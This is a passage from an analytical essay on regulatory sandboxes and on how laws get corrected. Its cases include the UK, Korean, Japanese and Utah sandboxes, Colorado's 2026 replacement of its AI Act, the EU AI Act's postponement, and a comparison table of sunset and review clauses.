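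Comparing sandbox firms with firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, gave almost the same result. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The FCA did not choose the entry dates at random, but funding followed similar trends in the different groups before entry. This is fairly good evidence that the sandbox helped firms raise money.

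Investors may trust a firm more because the FCA accepted it, or because a case officer has helped it through the rules. Both can happen without any change to the rules, so the effect isn't evidence that anyone corrected a law. The detailed results fit these explanations. The effect was strongest in the first six months and was no longer statistically significant after a year. It was also weaker for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help.

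### How often regulators reported a change

The World Bank reports that about half of regulators in a 2019 survey said live tests had led to changed regulations. Another 36 percent said they had fully authorized a firm, and 7 percent said a firm had changed its business model. These percentages match seven, five and one out of 14, so "about half" may be only seven regulators.

*Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) summarizes a survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people. Of the 62 regulators approached, 31 replied. Asked whether any of their innovation programmes had led to regulatory changes, 11 said yes and 13 said no. The question covered advice desks and other schemes as well as sandboxes, and all the answers came from the organizations running them.

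Many of the reported changes were new rules. Malaysia's central bank used its sandbox to draft requirements for checking customers' identities online, and Kenya's regulator used a trial to write guidelines for crowdfunded loans. These rules filled gaps in the law and did not remove overreach, so the share of sandboxes that corrected an overreaching rule is probably well below half.

Some of the changes might have happened without a sandbox. Officials told the World Bank that the changes often came from open discussion with firms, which a cheaper advice desk could also provide. A trial of QR code payments in Thailand led to common standards, but it relied on an existing national payment system. A better test would compare rules that firms had tried in a sandbox with similar rules that they had not, but the survey did not attempt this. CGAP's *Running Sandbox May Cost Over 1M, Survey Shows*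 found evidence that sandboxes helped bring about incremental change, but described their role in larger changes as unclear.

### South Korea's count of amended rules

South Korea has published counts of sandbox approvals and the rule changes that followed. Its sandbox opened in January 2019 and covered several industries. By the end of that year, officials had received 278 applications and approved 195 projects, according to Asia Economy.

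In April 2020 the government reported on 227 approved projects. Lee, in *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*, gives the results:

| Stage of rule changes | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 4% |
| Partly complete | 18 | 8% |
| In preparation | 64 | 28% |
| None reported | 136 | 60% |

The table counts projects, and one amendment can cover several, so the number of amended laws may be even smaller. But the programme was only 15 months old. An exemption could last two years and be extended for two more, and ministries normally changed the rules only after the exemption ended. The nine completed cases were therefore early, and the low share is weak evidence of failure.

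Complaints about the information and communications technology (ICT) sandbox had become more serious by 2026. Yun (2026), in *Care Robots*, reports that ministries have no duty to finish revising the law before a sandbox exemption ends. Home-sharing services still depend on exemptions, although the business model is more than ten years old. Critics say the sandbox has become a "regulatory reprieve" that leaves the underlying rules unchanged.

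Security tokens, securities recorded on a blockchain-based ledger, are the clearest Korean example of a statute changing after a trial. Lucent Block, a company that lets people invest in fractions of a building, entered the financial sandbox in 2021 and later had to extend its exemption. On January 15, 2026, the National Assembly passed amendments that gave security tokens a legal basis, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Amended Legislation Establishes Legal Ground for Introducing and Circulating Security Tokens* (2026). Choi, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Fintech 2026* that these securities had previously been available only in the sandbox, and that the amendments also cover fractional investment.

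The change came at least four years after Lucent Block's trial began. Legislators might have acted without the trials, but the sandbox probably gave them a stronger reason to act, because it had let companies build businesses that would lose their legal basis if the exemptions ended.

The government has also made it easier for companies to manage without an amendment. In 2020 it planned to extend exemptions whenever lawmaking ran late. Since April 2025, the ICT sandbox has had a legal basis for faster approval of projects that closely resemble earlier ones, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. Both measures protect companies from legislative delays, but they also reduce the pressure to change the law. Companies with exemptions may not want a general amendment, because it would let in their competitors.

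Companies are using the ICT sandbox less. Applications fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and approvals fell from 51 to 45. In the first seven months of 2026, there were 33 applications and eight approvals. *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다···샌드박스 지정 1년 새 80% 급감* (노, 2026) reports that securities firms received 13 approvals in the financial sandbox between January and September 2026, 80 percent fewer than a year earlier. It attributes the decline partly to delays in bringing digital assets and security tokens under the ordinary rules, and to a growing belief that a successful trial does not lead to a regular business.

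In August 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced that the government would require laws and regulations to be revised after trials. Such a duty could make ministries rewrite their own regulations and draft bills, but it could not make the National Assembly pass the bills. In October the government backed a bill offering about 320 exemptions in special regional zones. 김 (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, reports that officials had not counted how many of the exemptions were new. The government had not yet drafted most of its planned changes to general statutes, and a draft was due by the middle of 2027.

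### Firms that only need an answer

Japan's sandbox has been used much less. 経済産業省's *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果* (2026) reports 21 approvals by March 2026 in cases for which Japan's economy ministry was responsible. None came in the preceding 12 months, and the ministry's 2025 edition shows two in the year before that. These reports count approvals, so they don't show whether any law changed as a result.

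The ministry has received far more requests under another procedure, in which a company asks whether existing rules apply to something it plans to do. By March 2026 it had answered 302 of these, or about 14 for every sandbox approval. It answered 15 of the 302 in the last year.

Singapore's experience was similar. In three-quarters of the applications to its financial sandbox, the company either withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox. Many companies apparently wanted to know what the law allowed and did not need a waiver. An official answer is cheaper than a sandbox trial, but it helps other companies only if officials publish it.

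### Utah's AI agreements

Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* counts three American states that have passed laws creating AI sandboxes or similar programmes. In Utah, a company signs an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency whose rule it wants relaxed. The agreement loosens that rule for a limited time, and all other laws still apply.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has signed at least four agreements. In 2024 and 2025 it signed agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, for software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It signed another with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office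 Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The office describes a later agreement with Legion Health, on mental health care, as a 12-month test to gather data before any permanent change in the law.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah shows how narrow a waiver can be. Utah normally requires a doctor to issue prescriptions. The state agreed that for one year it would not enforce its professional licensing rules against Doctronic when the company's AI renews prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still have to see a doctor for a new prescription, and health privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* explains.

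The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the programme, effective May 6, 2026. A trial can still last up to 12 months, but the office may now extend it twice instead of once. The revision also created "joint interpretation" agreements, which companies can use when they only need to clarify how a rule applies to a product.

Utah comes closer than Britain to linking trials to amended laws. Before November 30 each year, the office must report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation. But legislators don't have to act on the report, and the office explains on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that "we also cannot rewrite a rule on our own". If the office finds that a rule is unnecessary, its report will count as authoritative notice, and the delay after notice will be measured from the date of that report. In the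 European Union, a similar report on stored phone records led to no amendment.

With two extensions, a company could operate under a waiver for three years while its competitors still have to obey the rule. The programme may expire before then, because the Utah Legislature's electronic copy of the 2026 law appears to give July 1, 2027 as the end date for the sandbox provisions. If so, legislators will have to decide whether to renew the sandbox, and they could consider its results then.

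### The European deadline

The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendment of the Act postponed it to August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment also created an EU-wide sandbox, run by the European AI Office, that gives priority to smaller companies.

The original timetable made the sandboxes due on the day many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were to take effect. Those rules now start in December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. A country that waits until the deadline will still have little time to learn from trials before companies must comply.

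### Favoured firms, consumers and small trials

Critics object that a sandbox favours the firms it admits. The World Bank warns that the first firms admitted may gain an advantage with investors, who see admission as a sign of official approval. The British study supports this concern, because firms the FCA chose later raised more money than similar firms outside the sandbox. Germany's financial regulators decided against a sandbox partly because they feared conflicts of interest.

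*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that Britain's sandbox had benefits beyond the participating firms. A regulator can also reduce participants' advantage by admitting their competitors. Amending the rule for everyone would be better, since admission to the sandbox would then matter much less.

The second objection is that waivers weaken consumer protection. To reduce this risk, most sandboxes cap the number of customers or the money at stake, and 70 percent of the regulators in the 2019 survey had safeguards for consumers. The World Bank found no recorded complaint against a sandbox firm in any country by 2020. That is mildly reassuring, but the trials were small and some harms take years to appear.

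Utah's office audits participants and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. But the 2026 revision removed restitution to users from the list of terms that defines regulatory relief. An agreement can still require restitution as a condition, though the word no longer appears in the law.

Small trials also provide limited evidence. The financial sandboxes in the 2019 survey had accepted only 200 of 522 applications between them, and British groups averaged about 25 firms. If an AI system renews 1,000 prescriptions without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million renewals would produce 3,000 serious mistakes.

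Admission rules make sandbox trial results harder to apply to other companies. Utah accepts only companies that can show they have the expertise and money to run a trial responsibly, so their results are weak evidence of what less careful companies would do if the state abolished the waived rule for everyone.

Officials can learn more from a small trial by comparing the old and new methods on the same cases. Upstart, a lender, used AI and unconventional data, such as applicants' education, to assess borrowers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau processed the same loan applications once with Upstart's model and once with traditional data. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more borrowers, at interest rates 16 percent lower. This comparison is more useful than a count of satisfied customers, although it takes longer to learn whether the additional borrowers repay.

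A small trial can also reveal common problems early, while few people are exposed to them, as Collingridge recommended. Its results can support a limited amendment better than a full repeal. If Doctronic's trial goes well, for example, Utah could let any company renew prescriptions for the same 192 drugs under the same safeguards, then consider adding more.

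## Colorado's AI Act and the EU AI Act, rewritten before they fully applied

In 2026 Colorado and the European Union each rewrote a broad AI law before its main duties took effect. Both laws had given companies roughly two years after enactment to comply, so legislators could make changes before any company paid a fine for breaking those duties. But they had not seen how the duties worked in practice, even on the limited scale of a sandbox trial.

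### Colorado's duties of 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defines as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" against people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The word "impact" matters because software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring tool trained on data about a company's past staff may rank women lower if the company mostly hired men.

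Colorado's AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially contribute to important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It divided responsibility between developers, who make a system, and deployers, who use it. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

A company can't easily tell in advance whether a court will think it has used reasonable care, so the Act also listed specific duties. A company that met them would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the duties.

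Suppose an employer bought software to rank job applicants. The developer had to give the employer enough documentation to assess the software, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. The employer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the software every year. It had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data about themselves, and let rejected applicants appeal, to a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. If the employer discovered that the software had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

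Because the definition covered only "unlawful" discrimination, the Act mostly targeted conduct other laws already banned. Its main addition was a duty to look for discrimination before anyone complained. An impact assessment can compare results for thousands of people, which a rejected applicant can't do because she sees only her own. But the employer had to pay for the assessment whether or not the software was biased.

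### Signed with reservations

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) quotes his letter to legislators, which warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state laws that could discourage innovation and competition. He hoped Congress would set national rules. If it didn't, he wanted the legislature to amend the Act using evidence-based recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the main duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026.

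His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had written it with a Connecticut senator so that the two states could pass identical laws, but Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version, and Rodriguez went ahead alone. He told the Senate that the bill had started out much broader and that it centered on discrimination in high-risk decisions.

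The attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few safeguards, but TechNet, an industry group, worried that Colorado would stand alone in its regulation and scare off entrepreneurs.

The delayed start probably made it easier for Polis to sign the Act despite his doubts, because companies had more than 20 months before they had to comply. An expiry date can similarly make a doubtful law easier to pass.

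### A postponement, then a lawsuit

Legislators tried and failed to change the Act's requirements in their regular session in 2025, and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In the special session, they did agree to postpone the Act's duties until June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views. It also claimed that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The National Law Review describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an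 executive order President Trump issued in December 2025.

The state did not contest an early pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from enforcing the Act or investigating violations until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested.

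This order is much weaker evidence of overreach than the injunctions that blocked the Child Online Protection Act. The judges in that case found the law probably unconstitutional. The Colorado judge approved a pause that both sides wanted, mainly because it would save them the cost of litigating, and said nothing about whether xAI was right.

The parties expected the legislature to act. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, explains that new legislation might overtake the lawsuit, and the order expressly covered any replacement passed in the same session. Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it on May 7, the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14.

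### Old and new duties

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and similar output about people. It applies when that output "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Output meets that test only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

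| Duty or safeguard | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment and annual review | Deployers | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes, in a shorter form |
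| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation before enforcement | Defence for companies that found and fixed violations | 60 days where a fix is possible, until 2030 |

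Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the new scope significantly narrower and the old duties burdensome. The change to human review could also matter a great deal. The old law required review if "technically feasible," which excused very little because a company can nearly always find a person to look at a decision again. Under the new standard, "commercially reasonable," a company can argue that reviewing thousands of rejected applications would cost too much.

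The new Act keeps existing discrimination law in place and clarifies how it applies to AI. A company cannot defend a discriminatory decision by blaming its software. If a court finds discrimination, it must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own conduct to the other. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the software in a way the developer never intended or advertised.

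People who suffer discrimination can therefore still sue under the older laws, but they will find it harder to discover that they have a case. A bank might tell a rejected borrower that its software gave her a low score and list the kinds of data it used. She could correct a wrong income figure, but the Act does not require anyone to correct the score itself. She also would not learn whether the software gave low scores to most people from her neighbourhood, which the Act requires no one to check.

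Large groups of companies are exempt from most or all of these duties, including insurers that already follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms, and most health-care providers and health insurers except when they act as employers. The 2024 Act also treated insurers and many banks as complying if they followed other rules.

Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new Act's first budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of an extra employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties, so the number of cases will depend heavily on his existing staff. In Illinois, by contrast, private plaintiffs enforced the biometric privacy law through thousands of lawsuits.

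### Whether the January 2027 start still holds

The new Act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, a date that neither the lawsuit nor the attorney general has changed. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the same date, as did *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) on November 20.

Enforcement may start later, because the April order also protects companies from action over violations of the replacement Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine thought xAI had to make this request by June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the new Act. The order's wording better supports counting the four weeks from when the attorney general adopts final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that enforcement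 was still suspended.

The attorney general must adopt those rules by January 1. If he adopts them that day, xAI will have until January 29 to ask for an injunction, and the court will then need time to decide. Unless the court changes its order, companies will have to comply from January 1, but the attorney general will probably never be able to penalize violations from the first weeks.

Businesses want more time to comply with Colorado's rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups objected in October to the tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The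 attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw points out that such a statement doesn't bind the office later.

The draft rules could also restore some of the breadth that the legislature removed. Under the October draft, officials would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had looked at its output about the applicant and reached the same result. Suppose a recruiter sees that the software ranked an application low, reads the application closely, and rejects it for her own reasons. The employer would have to show that she had judged independently. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accurate software. Without the presumption, though, a company could avoid the Act by having an employee approve every recommendation.

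EPIC, which had wanted stronger rules, said at the October 26 hearing that many of the drafts would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The legislature had settled the main dispute by removing duties, but it left the attorney general to decide how many companies the remaining duties would apply to.

### Retreat or refinement

EPIC, a privacy group, sees the 2026 Act as a serious loss. It says the Act removes the duty of care and the requirements for risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, and complains that many of the companies most likely to use these systems are exempt. It also notes that the Trump administration had made the 2024 Act a prime target, and that Polis had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed.

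The sponsors describe the change as a better balance. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez, who sponsored both Acts, calls the first "pretty aggressive" and says he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Senate President James Coleman says the bill reflects years of work and is reasonable for businesses. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) supports the sponsors' view, arguing that the new Act focuses on the results of AI systems instead of the technology.

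The new notices depend on results, because a company must give its fullest explanation to people it has turned down. But the 2024 Act was also about a result, discrimination, and the legislature removed every duty to prevent or measure it in advance, which can fairly be called a "retreat."

The effect of outside pressure is harder to judge. The legislature passed the bill within weeks of the lawsuit, and EPIC thinks the bill removed enough of the disputed provisions to make some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant. But Polis had asked for amendments on the day he signed the first Act, and legislators had already tried twice to agree on some. The lawsuit therefore doesn't explain why they wanted to change the law, although it may explain why they managed in two weeks what they had failed to do in 2025. The approaching June 30 start date would also have pushed them to agree, and industry had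 lobbied for changes throughout.

The 2024 Act was 727 days old when it was corrected, three days short of two years. It has no clear delay after notice, because neither Polis's letter, in which he predicted what the Act might do, nor the court's order was a finding that the Act went too far.

### Europe's timetable and the missing standards

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and phased it in. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems came last because companies needed the most time to prepare for them. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

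These rules were to apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone systems on a list of sensitive uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. They were to apply a year later, from August 2, 2027, to AI built into products that already had EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into technical standards with detailed procedures and tests. Companies don't have to use the standards, but regulators presume that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. The standards were due in 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Without them, each company would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant and risk a regulator disagreeing. Orrick's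 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that this problem helped cause the postponement.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after. Even if the standards were late, the rules would begin no later than December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products.

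The European Parliament and national governments kept these final dates but dropped the flexible start. The Commission's plan would have given companies the standards before the duties applied, but only six or twelve months' notice of the exact date. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the standards could be late again. Companies would then be approaching the deadline without standards, as they were in 2026, and would have a good argument for another postponement.

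### What the 2026 Regulation changed

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and came into force on July 27. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started six days later.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, stand-alone systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
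| High-risk, AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Colorado removed its AI Act's most demanding duties, while the EU mostly delayed its own. Most of the EU Act's high-risk duties are unchanged, so the postponement alone does not correct overreach. Unfinished standards were a reason to wait, but they don't show that the Act covered too much.

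Some of the other changes narrowed the Act permanently. AI in machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies still have to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use the simpler paperwork previously available only to small and medium-sized companies.

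The Regulation also widened the Act by banning AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Orrick explains that the bans apply both to products designed for these purposes and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards, where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The bans could therefore cover an ordinary image generator. Lewis Silkin says the bans came from the Parliament and were not in the Commission's proposal.

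The Parliament and governments also resisted the Commission's proposal to relax the rule on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems. The Commission wanted to let developers do this whenever it was necessary, but the final text requires it to be strictly necessary. Legislators who reopen a law to relax it can also add to it, as Congress did when it renewed section 702 in 2024.

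The delay will let some systems avoid the high-risk rules permanently. A stand-alone system that is on the EU market before December 2, 2027 has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 could offer it for years without a conformity assessment if it made no major changes. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The original Act had the same kind of exemption, but the postponement extends it to systems released over another 16 months. It also gives companies a reason to release systems early and avoid substantial improvements later.

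### Around Article 112

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the law regularly. Every year the Commission must consider whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, whether more systems need transparency rules and whether supervision is working. By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate.

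The 2026 changes began outside this schedule, with a proposal the Commission made under its ordinary legislative powers almost three years before the 2028 report was due. The annual review could not have postponed the high-risk rules, because it covers only the two lists. It could have led to the new bans, but those came from the Parliament.

The EU AI Act's review was timed to study experience with the rules, so it could not help with a problem that arose before they applied. The Commission had to act before August 2026 or let the rules start without standards. With the Data Retention Directive, it completed the compulsory review but never proposed an amendment. In both cases, the Commission's willingness to act mattered more than the review clause. Once it acted on the AI Act, the change took a little over eight months.

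The postponement also leaves less time to gather evidence for the reviews. On the original timetable, the 2029 evaluation would have come three years after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems took effect and two years after those for AI in products. If the evaluation stays on the date set in 2024, those periods will shrink to 20 months and one year. The 2028 report will come only eight months after the stand-alone rules start, and on the same day as the product rules.

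### Changing a law before it starts

Correcting a law before it takes effect avoids disputes over pending cases, like those that followed the amendment of Illinois's biometric privacy law. Colorado had no such cases because the main duties in its 2024 Act never took effect.

But companies have to hire advisers, examine their software and rewrite contracts before a law applies, so a late correction wastes some of that work. Colorado replaced its Act 47 days before the duties were due to begin, and the EU amended its own less than a week before. Companies that waited to prepare saved money, and may now expect other deadlines to move too.

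Delaying a law also harms the people it protects. Colorado has delayed its protections by 11 months, from February 2026 to January 2027. Someone who lost a job because of biased software in that time had no right under either Act to an explanation. She may not have known that software was involved, so she was unlikely to write to her legislator. Companies can usually estimate what a new duty will cost them, and trade associations will lobby on their behalf. Corrections made before a law takes effect will therefore probably favour the companies it regulates more often than the people it protects.

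The shortage of evidence matters more for some faults than for others. The EU's missing standards were apparent without applying its high-risk rules, and the faults in the Communications Decency Act were visible in its text. But the dispute over Colorado's impact assessments depended on how much they would cost and how much discrimination they would uncover. The 2024 Act was, in Zweifel-Keegan's words, "never implemented", so neither its critics nor its defenders could answer those questions from experience. Crenshaw also complains that the attorney general has not published figures on the cost of the new rules.

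If legislators do nothing, a law with a delayed start takes effect, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires. Opponents of a delayed law therefore have to win a vote to stop it, but they can first ask for a short postponement, which is easier to win than a repeal, and then ask again. Colorado's legislature postponed the act's duties once and replaced them before the new date. Starting some duties earlier than others would produce evidence sooner. Crenshaw suggests staged dates as an alternative to a full year's delay, beginning with the most important duties, such as human review.

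The duties that Colorado removed would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to assess their software every year and report any discrimination they found. Under the new Act, the attorney general must instead tell legislators each January, starting in 2028, how many cases he has brought, how many chances to fix violations he has offered, and how often companies failed to take them. Companies' right to 60 days to fix a violation ends on January 1, 2030, which will make the Act stricter unless legislators change it. They will have two of these reports before then.

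## What the cases share, and what statistical studies of sunset clauses add

Colorado replaced its AI Act within two years of passing it, while the British Parliament took 27 years to abolish its 20 mph speed limit for cars. The table compares these laws with the other main cases. Age at correction is measured from enactment, except for section 66A, which is measured from the date it came into force.

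| Law or rule | Built-in mechanism | Age at correction | Delay after notice | Who corrected it | Did the mechanism play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag law, as applied to cars | Sunset clause, renewed yearly | 31 years | No official finding | Parliament | No |
| 20 mph limit | Sunset clause, renewed yearly | 27 years | 24 years | Parliament | No |
| US encryption export limits | Sunset clause in the export statute | 7 years | 3 years 7 months | Commerce Department | No |
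| Communications Decency Act | Fast judicial review | 1 year 4 months | 1 year | Supreme Court | Yes |
| Child Online Protection Act (COPA) | Study commission | 10 years 3 months | 10 years | Federal courts | Partly, as evidence |
| India's section 66A | None | 5 years 5 months | No earlier finding | Supreme Court | – |
| US ban on breaking digital locks | Three-yearly review | Uncorrected after 28 years | Over 9 years so far | Librarian of Congress, temporarily | Yes, for exemptions |
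| End of the phone-unlocking exemption | Three-yearly review | 21 months | No official finding | Congress | No |
| Section 215 phone records | Sunset clause | 13 years 7 months | 1 year 6 months | Congress | Yes, after the leak |
| Section 702 searches | Sunset clause | 16 years | 2 years | Congress | Partly |
| EU Data Retention Directive | Review clause | 8 years | 3 years | EU Court of Justice | No |
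| UK surveillance Act of 2014 | Sunset clause and review | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 5 months | Parliament | Yes |
| UK surveillance Act of 2016 | Review clause | 1 year 11 months | 6 months | High Court, then ministers | No |
| Illinois biometric damages | Study committee, lapsed | 16 years | 1 year 6 months | State legislature | No |
| Colorado AI Act | Delayed start | 2 years | No official finding | State legislature | Yes |
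| EU AI Act | Delayed start and reviews | 2 years 1 month | 8 months | EU legislators | Start date yes, reviews no |
| South Korean rules on fractional investment | Sandbox | Not known | At least 4 years from the first trial | National Assembly | Probably |

Some of these entries are debatable. Parliament replaced the 2014 surveillance Act with one that widened the agencies' powers and tightened their supervision, and the EU mostly postponed its AI rules. The entry for section 702 refers to the limits on FBI searches that Congress passed in 2024 rather than to the section's lapse in June 2026, because surveillance has continued since then.

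### Long waits before notice

Twelve of the laws have a dated official finding against them, and seven of those were corrected within about two years of the finding. Most of the delay usually came before the finding. For section 215, section 702 and the Illinois damages, roughly nine-tenths of the time between enactment and correction had passed before any court or official body identified the problem. Some of that delay did little harm, as in the early years of the Illinois Act. But for the secret phone records programme, an earlier finding would probably have saved more time than a faster vote after 2013.

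The delay was longest for the 20 mph limit, COPA and the ban on breaking digital locks. The injunction against COPA and the temporary exemptions from the ban may have made a final correction less urgent.

### Organised losers and review dates

Organised opposition seems to matter more than a review date. Software companies, Illinois employers, and the firms facing new AI duties in Colorado and the EU all had trade associations, and all won changes outside any scheduled review. Phone owners also won back their exemption without waiting for the next review. Disabled video game players lost theirs because nobody filed the renewal form.

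The 20 mph limit doesn't fit this pattern, because motorists had a club and allies in both houses of Parliament and still waited decades. But the motorists were divided, and many other people feared cars. Repair firms are organised too, but so are the device makers and copyright owners who oppose them. Phone customers were much less organised than any of these groups, yet Congress ended the bulk collection of their records 18 months after the first ruling against it. Organisation probably helps most when the people a law burdens agree with each other and no equally organised group wants to keep the law.

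This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to call a group organised once it has won. A fair test would measure each side's membership or lobbying budget before anyone knew the result. Successful lobbying also does not show that a law went too far. Job applicants in Colorado had a weaker lobby than employers, but they may have had as much to lose.

### Courts, rights and short routes

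All five court rulings in the table that led to corrections concerned speech or privacy. Judges can strike down a statute only if it conflicts with a higher law, and excessive cost is rarely enough. The Illinois justices, for example, left the question of biometric damages to legislators.

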